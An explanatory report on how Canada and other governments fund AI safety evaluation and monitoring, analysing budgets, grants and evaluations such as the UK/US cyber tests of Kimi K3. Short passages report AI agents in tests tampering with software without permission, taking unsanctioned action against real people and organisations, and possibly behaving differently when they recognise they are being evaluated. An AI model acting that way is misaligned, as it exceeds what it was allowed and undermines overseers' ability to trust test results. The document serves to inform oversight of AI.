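# Government Funding for AI Safety Monitoring and Model Evaluation: Canada and Other National Programmes

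## What does a government buy when it funds AI monitoring and evaluation?

Governments fund AI monitoring and evaluation to find out what advanced AI models can do, how they behave and what people use them for. Most of the public bodies that do this work were set up in 2023 or later. Many are called AI safety institutes, and they focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

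News reports tend to give the funding as a single figure that covers several purposes. When Canada published a national AI strategy in June 2026, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised "transparent evaluations of AI models" from an expanded Canadian AI Safety Institute. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the C$50 million behind that promise also has to cover tracking emerging risks and technical research. A government can pay for one of these without getting the others.

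### One evaluation, from task to report

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, or "the UK institute") and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation ("the US centre") tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released that month. They wanted to know how far the model could carry a cyberattack on its own, and published their answer as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is the US centre; the Canadian institute happens to have the same initials.)

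One test used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a real flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model has to write code that exploits it. The score depends on the level the model reaches. A low level requires reproducing a crash, a higher one requires reading and writing memory at will, and the highest requires running code of the model's choosing on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, which in June had been the strongest cyber model with freely downloadable weights, scored 24%. Results at the highest level are more informative than the average score. Kimi K3 reached that level in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average.

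The testers also used a cyber range, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines with a planned 32-step attack route that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each capped at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, and completed the route once. The two bodies concluded from that single success that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

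They acknowledged that this proves little about a well-run network. Their range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included the attack route. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could also run only some of their tests, so their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error.

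The results came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, and by design included no verdict on whether the company should go ahead. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for its institute, said that an evaluation was not a pass/fail test and that the institute would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions.

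### Capability, safeguards, behaviour and monitoring

The Kimi K3 exercise was mainly a capability test, which measures what a model can do at its best. The testers switched off the system-level safeguards on the US models they used for comparison, because a refusal does not show whether a model could have done the task. In a safeguard test, testers leave the protections on and try to get past them. The UK institute, AISI, does a good deal of this, and in February 2026 it described on its blog an automated method for breaking the best-defended systems. The Kimi K3 runs also showed that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

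Behaviour tests measure what a model does when nobody has told it to do harm. In September 2026 the UK institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tampered without permission with software that other systems depend on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such results need careful interpretation because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently than it would elsewhere.

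A capability test can also reveal unsanctioned behaviour. The UK institute was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs, when it found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's account of the incident reasonably presents this as the kind of behaviour the institute exists to uncover, but the exercise was a routine capability test that was not meant to involve real-world targets.

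Risk monitoring is the continuous tracking of AI capabilities, incidents and misuse, as distinct from testing one model. It doesn't always involve testing. In spring 2026 the UK institute analysed 177,000 tools built for AI agents to learn what tasks agents were doing. Other monitoring repeats the same test over time to find trends that a single evaluation could not show. By July 2026 the institute had found that recent open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

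A single result also becomes outdated quickly. AISI found that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could finish a second cyber range, which no model had done before. This changed the institute's estimate of frontier capabilities without any new model release. Monitoring is therefore a running cost, because one round of tests measures only what models can do at the time.

### Why governments wanted their own testers

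The political case dates from the autumn of 2023, a week before the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations building it. He said that they were competing to build the best models fastest, and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

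His first claim was too strong. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that a few nonprofit groups had begun testing models in late 2022 and early 2023. The founding paper argued more carefully that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, that developers' tests followed no common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results. This argument doesn't depend on the companies being careless or dishonest.

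The point about national security holds for tests that need secret knowledge, for example about weapons. But it applies to fewer tests than Sunak implied, since the European Union has hired a nonprofit to lead its work on chemical and biological risks.

On 2 November 2023, Canada, nine other countries and the European Union discussed testing at Bletchley with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's statement as chair, records their agreement that models should be tested both before and after release. It says governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in public testing capability, but does not commit them to a sum or a date. The UK government's press release called this a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models solely to the companies, though under the statement developers still had a duty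 to test their own models.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI, usually without power to regulate it. Britain and the United States announced their institutes at about the same time, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave and find that each is a technical body inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

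Such a body depends on developers' consent. Eight developers agreed at Bletchley to let the UK institute check their products before launch, but the institute then had difficulty getting access, as Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*. Araujo and colleagues still see advantages in this arrangement, because a small expert body without powers stays out of political fights and companies know that the government can legislate if they refuse. An AI safety institute does not necessarily test models itself. Japan's institute announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on its partners' evaluations.

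### Four channels for public money

To evaluate a frontier model, a government needs staff, computing power, secure facilities, test methods and access to the model, which together make up its evaluation capacity. Governments fund these through four channels, none of which covers all five.

The most direct purchase is an in-house technical team. AISI describes itself as a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests leading systems before their release and informs policymakers. The government gets staff who can repeat a test when the next version appears and who can work with sensitive government knowledge. But the funding includes no right to access the models, and according to the institute's founding paper, its research would depend on access that companies had only pledged. A team's own budget also may not show its full cost. The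 UK government, for example, promised the institute priority use of national AI supercomputers, which belong to a separate programme.

Research grants pay universities and other outside groups to develop methods that an in-house team may have no time for. The UK institute has offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on making society more resilient to AI, and in February 2026 it announced 60 projects under a larger scheme, the Alignment Project. (The £27 million total for that scheme includes money from a coalition of partners, so it would be wrong to book all of it as British public spending.)

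Grants do not buy a permanent capacity to evaluate AI. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that all of them ran on time-limited resources. None could document a standing operation with dedicated computing, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. Some of the studies were good, but their funding did not cover further testing as models changed. Twelve projects from one continent are a narrow base for generalising, but grant-funded teams anywhere disperse when the grant ends unless somebody else pays them.

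A contract with an outside tester is more specific about what the government gets. The EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, put out a €9.08 million tender in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A consortium led by the nonprofit FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026), FAR.AI has agreed to deliver risk models, evaluation tools and adversarial testing over three years. Risk monitoring is a separate item, delivered as regular briefings on new models and incidents.

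A government that hires a contractor gets scarce expertise without having to recruit it, but much of that expertise leaves with the contractor. Several governments may also hire the same people. SecureBio (2026), a member of the consortium, already held a contract from the US centre for biological evaluations. Sharing a supplier avoids duplicated effort, but it makes the two governments less able to check each other's results, even though they have separate budgets.

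The last channel is a regulator's budget, which buys authority. In the notice for the same tender, the EU AI Office cited its powers to monitor compliance with the AI Act and to evaluate general-purpose models. The European Commission can also request that a provider reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. No first-wave institute has comparable powers. But legal powers don't supply the technical expertise needed to build a cyber range, and the office issued the notice to find contractors to help it with monitoring and evaluation.

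### Reading a budget claim

Politicians call a funding announcement a commitment. An appropriation is money that a legislature has approved by law, and spending is money that has been paid out. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) uses "commitment" much more strictly, defining an obligation as a legally binding commitment, such as a signed contract. An agency can take on obligations once a law gives it budget authority, and the resulting payments are called outlays. Budget authority that an agency has not obligated in time usually lapses, and Congress can cancel it earlier.

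Suppose a minister announces $60 million over five years for AI evaluation. By the end of the first year, the accounts might look like this.

| Figure | $ million | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, five years | 60 | The minister's speech |
| New money | 40 | The other 20 moves over from an existing research programme |
| Planned for year one | 4 | The plan rises to 17 in each of the last two years |
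| Voted for year one | 3 | The legislature approves less than the plan |
| Under contract | 2.5 | The remaining 0.5 lapses |
| Paid out | 1.5 | Another 1 falls due the following year |
| Paid out for testing models | 0.6 | The rest went on university grants |

All seven figures are correct, and a press release could use any of them. Dividing the headline figure by five gives $12 million a year, three times what the plan allots to year one. If the minister announces "a further $30 million" over three years when the programme ends, and nothing else funds the work, funding will fall from $17 million a year to $10 million, even though the announcement sounds like an increase.

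People misread real funding figures in the same way. Araujo and colleagues, drawing on an earlier survey, listed the UK institute's funding as £100 million until 2030. In the institute's founding paper, the government described £100 million as the initial investment in the institute's predecessor, a taskforce. It promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount, not a fixed total, for the rest of the decade if the need persisted. The money was also to come from an R&D budget that the government was already increasing, so adding the institute's funds to that budget would count them twice.

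In Canada, the government can announce funding before Parliament votes on it. The House of Commons votes on the government's spending plans, called the Estimates, and the accompanying bills before the end of each of the year's three supply periods (Library of Parliament, 2025). Most new budget measures need that approval, the Parliamentary Budget Officer noted in May 2026. The 2024 budget, which contained the first money for the Canadian institute, came out more than a month after that year's Main Estimates. According to the Parliamentary Budget Officer, the Estimates therefore included none of the budget's C$12.5 billion in additional spending.

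Actual spending can be harder to trace. An analyst from the same office told a parliamentary committee some years ago that Canada's public accounts had not broken down actual spending by budget measure (testimony on openparliament.ca). If that is still the practice, an outsider can find out what a minister promised and what Parliament approved, but has to ask the department what it spent.

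## How much has Canada committed, and who receives it?

Canada has promised its AI safety institute C$100 million, in two announcements of C$50 million each. The first, in the federal budget of April 2024, covers five years, and more than half of it goes to a research organisation outside government. The second came in the national AI strategy of June 2026, and the government did not say how many years it covers. Neither announcement sets an amount for testing models.

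### The first C$50 million

Canada's Budget 2024 set aside C$2.4 billion for AI, according to *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) prepared to help ministers answer questions in Parliament. Most of the money, C$2 billion, was for computing power. Regional development agencies got C$200 million to support AI start-ups and speed up adoption, and a programme that helps smaller businesses build and use AI got C$100 million. Workers whose jobs AI affects were allocated C$50 million over four years. The remaining C$50 million, about 2% of the package, was to create the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

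The government launched the institute seven months later, on 12 November 2024. Its press release, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), gave the "initial budget" as C$50 million over five years. CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) shows that this was the same money announced in April, so adding the two announcements would count it twice. The government also presented the institute as a companion to its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill to regulate AI systems that Parliament never passed.

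C$50 million over five years averages C$10 million a year, but actual spending is probably less even. The five years appear to have begun with 2024–25, since Canada's fiscal year runs from April to March and the largest agreement under the programme ends on 31 March 2029. More than half of that year had passed before the institute opened.

### Three organisations share it

ISED houses the institute and runs a dedicated office for it. According to the launch release, the office oversees the research agenda and deals with international partners. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025) similarly describes its role as policy coordination and international engagement. Neither document describes the office as testing models itself. Two other organisations run the institute's two research streams.

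The larger known share, C$27 million (54% of the total), goes to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a Toronto non-profit that has been the government's partner on national AI research since 2017. CIFAR receives the money under a contribution agreement, a contract by which a department funds an outside organisation for a stated purpose and under set conditions.

The government's public database, ISED's *Grants and Contributions*, lists the agreement as running from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029, which works out at about C$6.1 million a year. Its purpose is research on "critical questions related to AI safety". ISED expects the agreement to add to scientific knowledge, get universities, companies and public bodies to work together, give policymakers material on AI safety, train and retain specialists, and share research results. None of these outcomes requires CIFAR to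 evaluate frontier models.

CIFAR (2024) included the evaluation of advanced models among the areas its researchers would work on, along with detecting AI-generated content, protecting privacy and making AI safe for high-risk uses. Evaluation projects have to compete with those other subjects for the same C$27 million. According to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026), the C$1 million that Canada put into joint alignment research with the UK institute also comes through this programme, so it is not an extra commitment.

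A scientific committee guides how CIFAR uses the money. It includes people from CIFAR, the National Research Council and Canada's three national AI institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. They know the field well, but they also come from the organisations whose researchers are most likely to do the work, although CIFAR advertised three seats for other members. In *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025), the programme's co-directors said they wanted to build a community of AI safety specialists. They planned to start with known and emerging risks and leave aside the longer-term question of whether AI could threaten humanity's survival.

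The National Research Council (NRC), the federal government's research agency, runs the second stream. Its memorandum of understanding with ISED covers projects that the government directs. These can address government priorities such as cybersecurity or involve joint work with safety institutes abroad. ISED's 2025 note lists benchmarks and evaluations for AI models among the project subjects so far, along with deepfake detection and safe robots. This stream is the closest thing in the 2024 arrangement to an in-house testing team. It is also harder to follow from outside, because a memorandum between two federal bodies is not a grant or contribution and has no equivalent of CIFAR's database entry.

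The government allocated more than half of the budget to research before it had worked out what its evaluations would be, which helps to explain the emphasis on research. CIFAR's agreement began four days before the launch. At the launch, a senior official told the news outlet The Logic that the institute's mandate included testing models, but that Ottawa had not decided which risks to test for or whether to test before release.

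### The C$23 million outside CIFAR

Subtracting C$27 million from C$50 million leaves C$23 million, or C$4.6 million a year over five years, to cover ISED's office, the NRC's projects and any other work the institute does. In the launch release and the two ministerial notes, the government did not specify how this money is divided between the office and the NRC, and gave no staff numbers.

If one technical employee costs about C$200,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, C$4.6 million would pay for about 23 people, with nothing left for computing power, secure facilities or travel. Fewer than that could work on evaluation, since some of the money pays for policy and diplomatic work.

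The institute can draw on more than its own budget. According to ISED's 2025 note, it relies on existing resources and partnerships. The NRC already had AI researchers, and since 2017 the government has put about C$742 million into its Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which built up the three national institutes. The institute might also be able to use a secure computing facility that the NRC will lead with Shared Services Canada, the government's IT agency. Budget 2024 includes C$95 million for the facility, as part of C$2 billion for computing. It could be useful for testing unreleased models or working with classified information.

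But ISED's 2026 note does not reserve any part of the facility for the institute. The institute may have to queue behind other government work, which is a problem for a tester with three weeks before a model's release. Borrowed staff present the same problem. An NRC researcher who spends a fifth of her time on AI safety is useful for a year-long project but much less so for testing at short notice.

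The C$27 million agreement spans several years and depends on annual votes in Parliament, so the amount ISED has paid out is a separate figure. According to ISED's *2025–26 Departmental Plan*, the institute's contribution programme runs from 2025–26 to 2028–29, and Parliament appropriates the money each year through the Estimates. If ISED makes all the payments within those four fiscal years, the average is C$6.75 million a year, a little more than the agreement's own dates imply.

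Payments to CIFAR should be the easiest part to check. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Transfer payments*, a section of the federal public accounts, lists the money available and the money used for each of ISED's contributions. For example, ISED had C$36.3 million available for Connect to Innovate, a rural internet programme, but spent C$34 million and let C$2.3 million lapse. CIFAR's separate line of C$22.7 million for the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, an older programme, could be mistaken for the safety money. The cost of the institute's office and of the NRC's work would not appear among the contributions.

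### The second C$50 million

The second C$50 million comes from AI for All, the strategy of 4 June 2026. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises the money for risk tracking, research and "transparent evaluations". Four days later, ISED described it in a note as "additional", so it comes on top of the 2024 sum.

Neither document gives a period. The best clue is the Prime Minister's announcement that the strategy would introduce its investments and programmes over the next five years. That would fit C$10 million a year until 2030–31, but it describes the whole strategy and does not commit ISED to a schedule for the institute. The annual budget depends heavily on the period. The table assumes that the government spreads each sum evenly and that the first one ends in 2028–29.

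| Period of the second C$50 million | Total per year, 2026–27 to 2028–29 | Total per year, 2029–30 and 2030–31 |
|---|---|---|
| Five years, starting in 2026–27 | C$20 million | C$10 million |
| Three years, starting in 2026–27 | C$26.7 million | Nothing |
| Five years, starting in 2029–30 | C$10 million | C$10 million |

Under the first reading, the institute's budget doubles for three years and then halves. Under the second, the institute gets the most money while models are improving quickly, but has no funding from April 2029 unless a later government provides more. Under the third, it never grows, which is hard to reconcile with the government's promise to expand it, although the wording does not strictly rule this out.

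The government has not divided the money among the three tasks either. If each got a third, evaluations would receive C$16.7 million, or C$3.3 million a year over five years. Research could easily take more than a third. If ISED splits the second sum as it split the first, CIFAR would get another C$27 million, and evaluations would share the rest with risk monitoring and administration. This split may affect the institute's ability to test models more than the funding period does.

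It's also unclear who will receive the money. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reported the C$50 million together with new money for Mila, Amii and the Vector Institute, but the strategy itself names only the Canadian institute. Money for university projects would not give the government a permanent testing team.

Even the word "transparent" is ambiguous. It most naturally means that the institute will publish the methods and results of its evaluations. In its June note, ISED instead wrote "transparency evaluations", which would mean tests of how open a developer or a model is. This appears to be an error, since the strategy and the Prime Minister's announcement both use "transparent". The government has not said what the institute must publish, or what it may withhold for security or commercial reasons.

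*Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026) puts the strategy's total at C$2.3 billion. The institute gets C$50 million of that, or 2.2%, almost the same share as in the 2024 package. The strategy adds C$700 million to the Compute Access Fund, which helps businesses pay for computing, and C$500 million to the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which promotes AI adoption and helps companies bring products to market. According to McLauchlan, it also provides C$130 million to commercialise AI research. A new programme to help artists and other creators use AI gets C$50 million.

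### What Budget 2026 added

The budget of 5 November 2026 was the next chance to set funding and dates for the strategy's promises. Its security chapter, *A safe and sovereign Canada* (Government of Canada, 2026), includes the safe and responsible use of AI among the government's aims. The new measures listed at the start of the chapter are for the military, the defence industry, online safety and disaster preparedness in First Nations communities. The list omits the institute, but it is only a selection, so the budget may still fund the June promise.

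The large new sum for digital spending was for the government's own technology. *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) describes C$1 billion for adopting AI in federal departments and services. *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* (Osborne, 2026), written for the Canadian Shield Institute, a policy research group, reports a C$1 billion fund to speed up IT projects, without specifying which ones. Both descriptions may be right, but it would be premature to count the whole billion as AI spending.

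The main new item for safeguards was C$176.3 million over five years for a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission (Cole, 2026, *Ottawa earmarks $176 million to establish online super regulator*). The commission would get C$35 million a year, about three and a half times the institute's original annual budget.

### Safety money that is not evaluation money

The commission's job is to regulate social media and chatbot companies and to oversee privacy in the private sector. Under the government's plans, it could set rules, demand transparency, issue binding orders and compel audits. It could fine a company up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is higher.

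The Canadian institute does not have these powers, and its work is different. An audit might examine how a chatbot company protects children or handles personal data, while the institute is supposed to find out whether a new model can, for example, break into a computer network. The two could overlap, because many popular chatbots run on frontier models and a regulator may need technical help to judge a company's answers. So far that is only a possibility. When the budget came out, Parliament had not yet passed Bill C-36, which contains the commission's privacy powers, and the government had earlier estimated that setting up the commission could take as long as 18 months. Cole also noted criticism of the legislation's broad mandate and of the surveillance it might lead to.

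Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, launched the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build AI systems that are safe by design. In September 2026, Canada promised it C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to Yoon (2026), in *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*. LawZero's press release (2026) described the joint funding as "up to" C$300 million. In February 2026, the two countries had named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

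The money is for building a model called Scientist AI. The model will have no memory or goals of its own and will act as a check on other models, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reported that it is meant to monitor AI agents and limit what they do. LawZero plans to use the funding to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

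Canada's C$150 million for LawZero is clearly spending on AI safety, but not on model evaluation. It is one and a half times everything Canada has promised the institute. The institute is supposed to tell the government what other developers' models can do now, whereas LawZero is developing its own model, Scientist AI, which may not work. If it does, evaluators might use it to monitor other systems during tests. They would have to evaluate Scientist AI first, because a monitor that misses dangerous behaviour would falsely reassure them. Counting the C$150 million as evaluation funding would more than double Canada's apparent evaluation budget, although none of it pays for testing commercial models.

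Two other items in the strategy are more closely related to testing. The Canada Trusted AI Certification programme is meant to help people identify trustworthy AI products. The strategy also includes renewed funding for the Standards Council of Canada's AI programme, to support standards-based testing and certification and to help shape international standards. The entries for these two programmes list no funding amounts.

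Certification is narrower than evaluation. A certifier checks whether a product meets a set of existing requirements, then gives or refuses a label. This can work well for a hiring tool or a customer service chatbot, but it works less well when testers are looking for abilities that nobody has seen before, because there is no requirement to check against. Shoppers may also take a label as a general assurance of safety, which the UK institute has been careful never to give. If the institute's tests end up supporting the certification scheme, the government will have to explain what the label covers.

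Canada also pays to track AI in the economy. Budget 2025 proposed C$4.5 million a year, all from existing departmental money, for a Statistics Canada programme that measures AI and other technology. That is almost as much per year as the institute's C$4.6 million outside CIFAR. Under the strategy, the government plans to use the programme to track AI's effects on work and society. This monitoring doesn't cover the capabilities, incidents and misuse that the institute has promised to follow.

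### Adoption and safeguards

These figures support the criticism that Canada spends far more on spreading AI than on finding out whether it is safe. In the June strategy, the two increases for business computing and regional adoption total C$1.2 billion, 24 times the institute's new money. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* described the AI minister, Evan Solomon, as having "aggressively encouraged AI adoption" since he took the job in May 2025. Riehl found few details in the strategy about how the government would regulate the industry.

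On 13 October 2026, the Federal Economic Development Agency for Southern Ontario's *Government of Canada expands support to adopt and commercialize artificial intelligence* (2026) made the C$500 million for regional adoption available. ISED's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), published the same day, covers evaluation methods and other shared work but mentions no money.

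The gap is smaller if the comparison includes everything the government has done to make AI safer. The institute's C$50 million, LawZero's C$150 million and the commission's C$176 million add up to about C$376 million in commitments during 2026. The C$1.2 billion for adoption is a little over three times as much. That is still a large gap, and some of the commission's money will go to social media and privacy work that has little to do with AI. But the criticism applies much more strongly to funding for evaluation than to funding for safeguards in general.

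Ratios like these also have limits, because computing for thousands of businesses is bound to cost more than a team of testers. Even a very well-funded institute would look small in comparison. The adoption figures are also commitments, and the money can take a long time to reach recipients. By May 2026, two years after the budget that created the Compute Access Fund, the government had allocated C$66 million of the fund's C$300 million. The strategy added C$700 million to the fund the following month.

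The government argued in the strategy that "trust makes adoption possible" and that protecting people from harm allows a country to move faster. It cited a study that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and noted that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. Only 12% of businesses were using AI to produce goods or services, and the government wants 60% by 2034. CIFAR had made a similar case for the institute in 2024, citing studies that found safety concerns were keeping many Canadian businesses from using AI.

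This argument has some merit, but the strategy also contains evidence against it. Among firms that have not adopted AI, 78% told Statistics Canada that they did not see how it would benefit their goods or services. The government calls this "a translation problem", and no safety test will solve it. Low trust may be a bigger obstacle for individuals, though it's hard to know how many would change their minds because a public body had tested a frontier model.

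The argument from trust also fits poorly with evaluators' work, because a good evaluation may find that a popular model is dangerous, and publishing the result could make people trust AI less, at least for a while. If the aim is to get more businesses to use AI, privacy laws, training courses and a certification label are probably better value than a team that tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. The stronger reason to pay for such a team is that the government needs to know about the risks whether or not anyone adopts AI. The strategy includes a commitment along these lines, to work with frontier AI companies to protect Canadians and critical systems from cyber and national security threats, but the government did not attach a sum to it.

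## What has the Canadian institute produced?

In its first two years, the Canadian institute has mostly produced research projects. CIFAR had announced 24 by the end of March 2026, and the NRC had started at least 13 by late 2025. The institute has also joined other countries in testing models and published advice on how to report an evaluation. It doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of a frontier model under its own name, or any regular report on AI risks.

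### CIFAR's 24 projects

CIFAR announced its first ten projects in June 2025. Each receives a one-year Catalyst Grant of C$100,000, which supports up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*).

Two of the ten projects address false information. One team is building CIPHER, a tool to help civil society groups detect foreign interference. Another wants to protect knowledge graphs, the structured collections of facts behind some chatbots and search tools, from tampering. Four projects focus on generative models. Yoshua Bengio's project aims to develop a guardrail that monitors AI agents, similar to what LawZero is now building with far more money. The other three plan to stop image generators from reproducing private data or explicit material, to use debate to improve how AI agents reason about social norms, and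 to automate the search for weaknesses in language models.

The remaining four deal with AI in practical use. One would give automated chemistry laboratories a recorder like an aircraft's black box. The other three cover programmers' control over AI assistants, formal rules for AI agents at work, and safety testing for robots, self-driving cars and coding software.

In November 2025, CIFAR added two Solution Networks, which fund teams for longer. ISED describes one as a response to AI-generated content entering the justice system. The other tries to reduce models' bias against the dialects of linguistic minorities.

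The awards for these 12 projects total C$2.4 million, an average of C$200,000, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). The ten grants account for C$1 million and the two networks for the other C$1.4 million. The total is well under half of the C$6.1 million a year that CIFAR's agreement provides on average. It is also a commitment, and some of it is probably for later years.

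CIFAR funded two more rounds of projects in 2026. In February, it gave four projects C$165,000 each for a year, with a possible second year, as part of the alignment research that the UK institute leads. Brooks also mentions computing and expert support. In March, eight more projects, which draw on the social sciences and humanities, shared over C$1 million (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). One tests a way for Indigenous communities to govern AI, and another uses economic theory to let the public steer how models behave.

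The four rounds total about C$4.1 million, or 15% of the C$27 million, when CIFAR's agreement was nearly a third of the way through its term. Most of the money had not yet gone to a named project, but CIFAR has other costs to cover and research programmes often start slowly, so the rest isn't necessarily idle.

### How many of them evaluate models?

The table sorts the 24 projects by main purpose, going by CIFAR's short descriptions. A few could go in a different column.

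| Round | Projects | Amount | Evaluate existing models | Develop evaluation methods | Other safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Grants, June 2025 | 10 | C$1 million | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 | C$1.4 million | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Alignment projects, February 2026 | 4 | C$0.66 million | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Catalyst Projects, March 2026 | 8 | Over C$1 million | 3 | 1 | 4 |
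| Total | 24 | About C$4.1 million | 3 | 4 | 17 |

Even the three experiments in the first column are evaluations only in a loose sense. One tests whether repeated conversations with a chatbot change voters' political attitudes more than a single conversation does. Another examines when a chatbot's displays of empathy lead people to trust it too much in health care. The third tests whether an AI "red team" can catch biased information before it distorts a public consultation. These experiments are worthwhile, but they measure how AI affects people, and none is meant to test whether the newest model can do something like break into a network.

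The four methods projects could be more useful to a testing body. They cover automated attacks on language models, safety tests for AI in robots and cars, standards for certifying AI in professional roles, and statistics for rare failures. The last project, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, addresses a basic weakness of ordinary testing, which is that it can easily miss rare failures. If a model gives dangerous advice once in every 100,000 conversations, a thousand test conversations would have only about a 1% chance of catching it. But a service that handles ten million conversations a day would give that advice about 100 times daily.

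If the March projects got equal shares, the seven projects in these two columns received about C$0.9 million in total, or 3% of the C$27 million.

The same exercise isn't possible for the 13 government-directed projects because ISED names only a few of their subjects, such as the risks of autonomous AI agents, and gives no titles, budgets or results. Some of the projects are clearly about evaluation, though the public cannot tell how many, and the institute's most relevant work may well be among the 13.

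### The Vector Institute's test of 11 models

The best-documented Canadian evaluation came from the Vector Institute in April 2025. Companies tend to advertise their own benchmark results, and Hemmadi (2025) reported that Vector wanted to provide a more objective assessment. Vector's *State of Evaluation Study* (2025) covers 11 models. Five have downloadable weights: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Command R+ from the Canadian company Cohere, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1. The six closed models are OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

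Vector's engineers ran the models on 16 benchmarks. Vector Institute's *Evaluation Leaderboard* lists 11 that test basic knowledge and reasoning, from grade-school maths to graduate-level science and questions that combine text with images. The other five give a model tools and a task with several steps. Two of these are hacking challenges, one tests whether a model will carry out harmful requests, and the last two cover software engineering and general problem-solving. (Vector's article also names OSWorld, a test of how well a model operates a computer, but the leaderboard does not list it.)

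The closed models generally did better, especially on complex tasks, although DeepSeek-R1 was competitive on most benchmarks. All 11 struggled with tasks that needed open-ended planning. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the strongest on multi-step tasks, and they refused harmful requests more often than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most models did much worse on questions with images when they had to write an answer instead of choosing one from a list.

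Every model did poorly on the software engineering benchmark. Vector ran the tests with a general-purpose agent program and noted that results were poor without software built for the task. The scores therefore partly reflect the test setup and could lead a government to underestimate what a determined user could get the same models to do.

Vector released the results, benchmarks and code, which would let another team repeat the study on newer models. It also published logs of each run, so outsiders can check how a model answered a particular question. The tests ran on Inspect Evals, an open-source collection that Vector had built with the UK institute and Arcadia Impact.

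Vector did not name a separate funder for the study. According to Vector Institute (2025), the organisation is funded by Ontario, the federal government through the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, and industry sponsors. The sponsors include Cohere, so Vector was testing a model from one of its own funders. Vector's article mentions the sponsorship in a feature on Cohere's multilingual AI work, but does not present it as a possible conflict of interest.

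Davidson presents the study as a highlight of CIFAR's safety programme, which seems to give the programme too much credit. Vector published the study two months before CIFAR announced its first safety grants, and it is not one of the 12 projects that CIFAR funded in 2025. Vector doesn't credit the Canadian institute in its announcements either. The programme may have helped in some other way, but the study is better evidence of what Canada's older AI funding could do.

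It also has limits as a safety evaluation. Apart from the hacking and harmful-request tests, it mostly measured general ability. All 11 models were already on the market, and by late 2026 they were badly out of date.

### The agreement with Cohere

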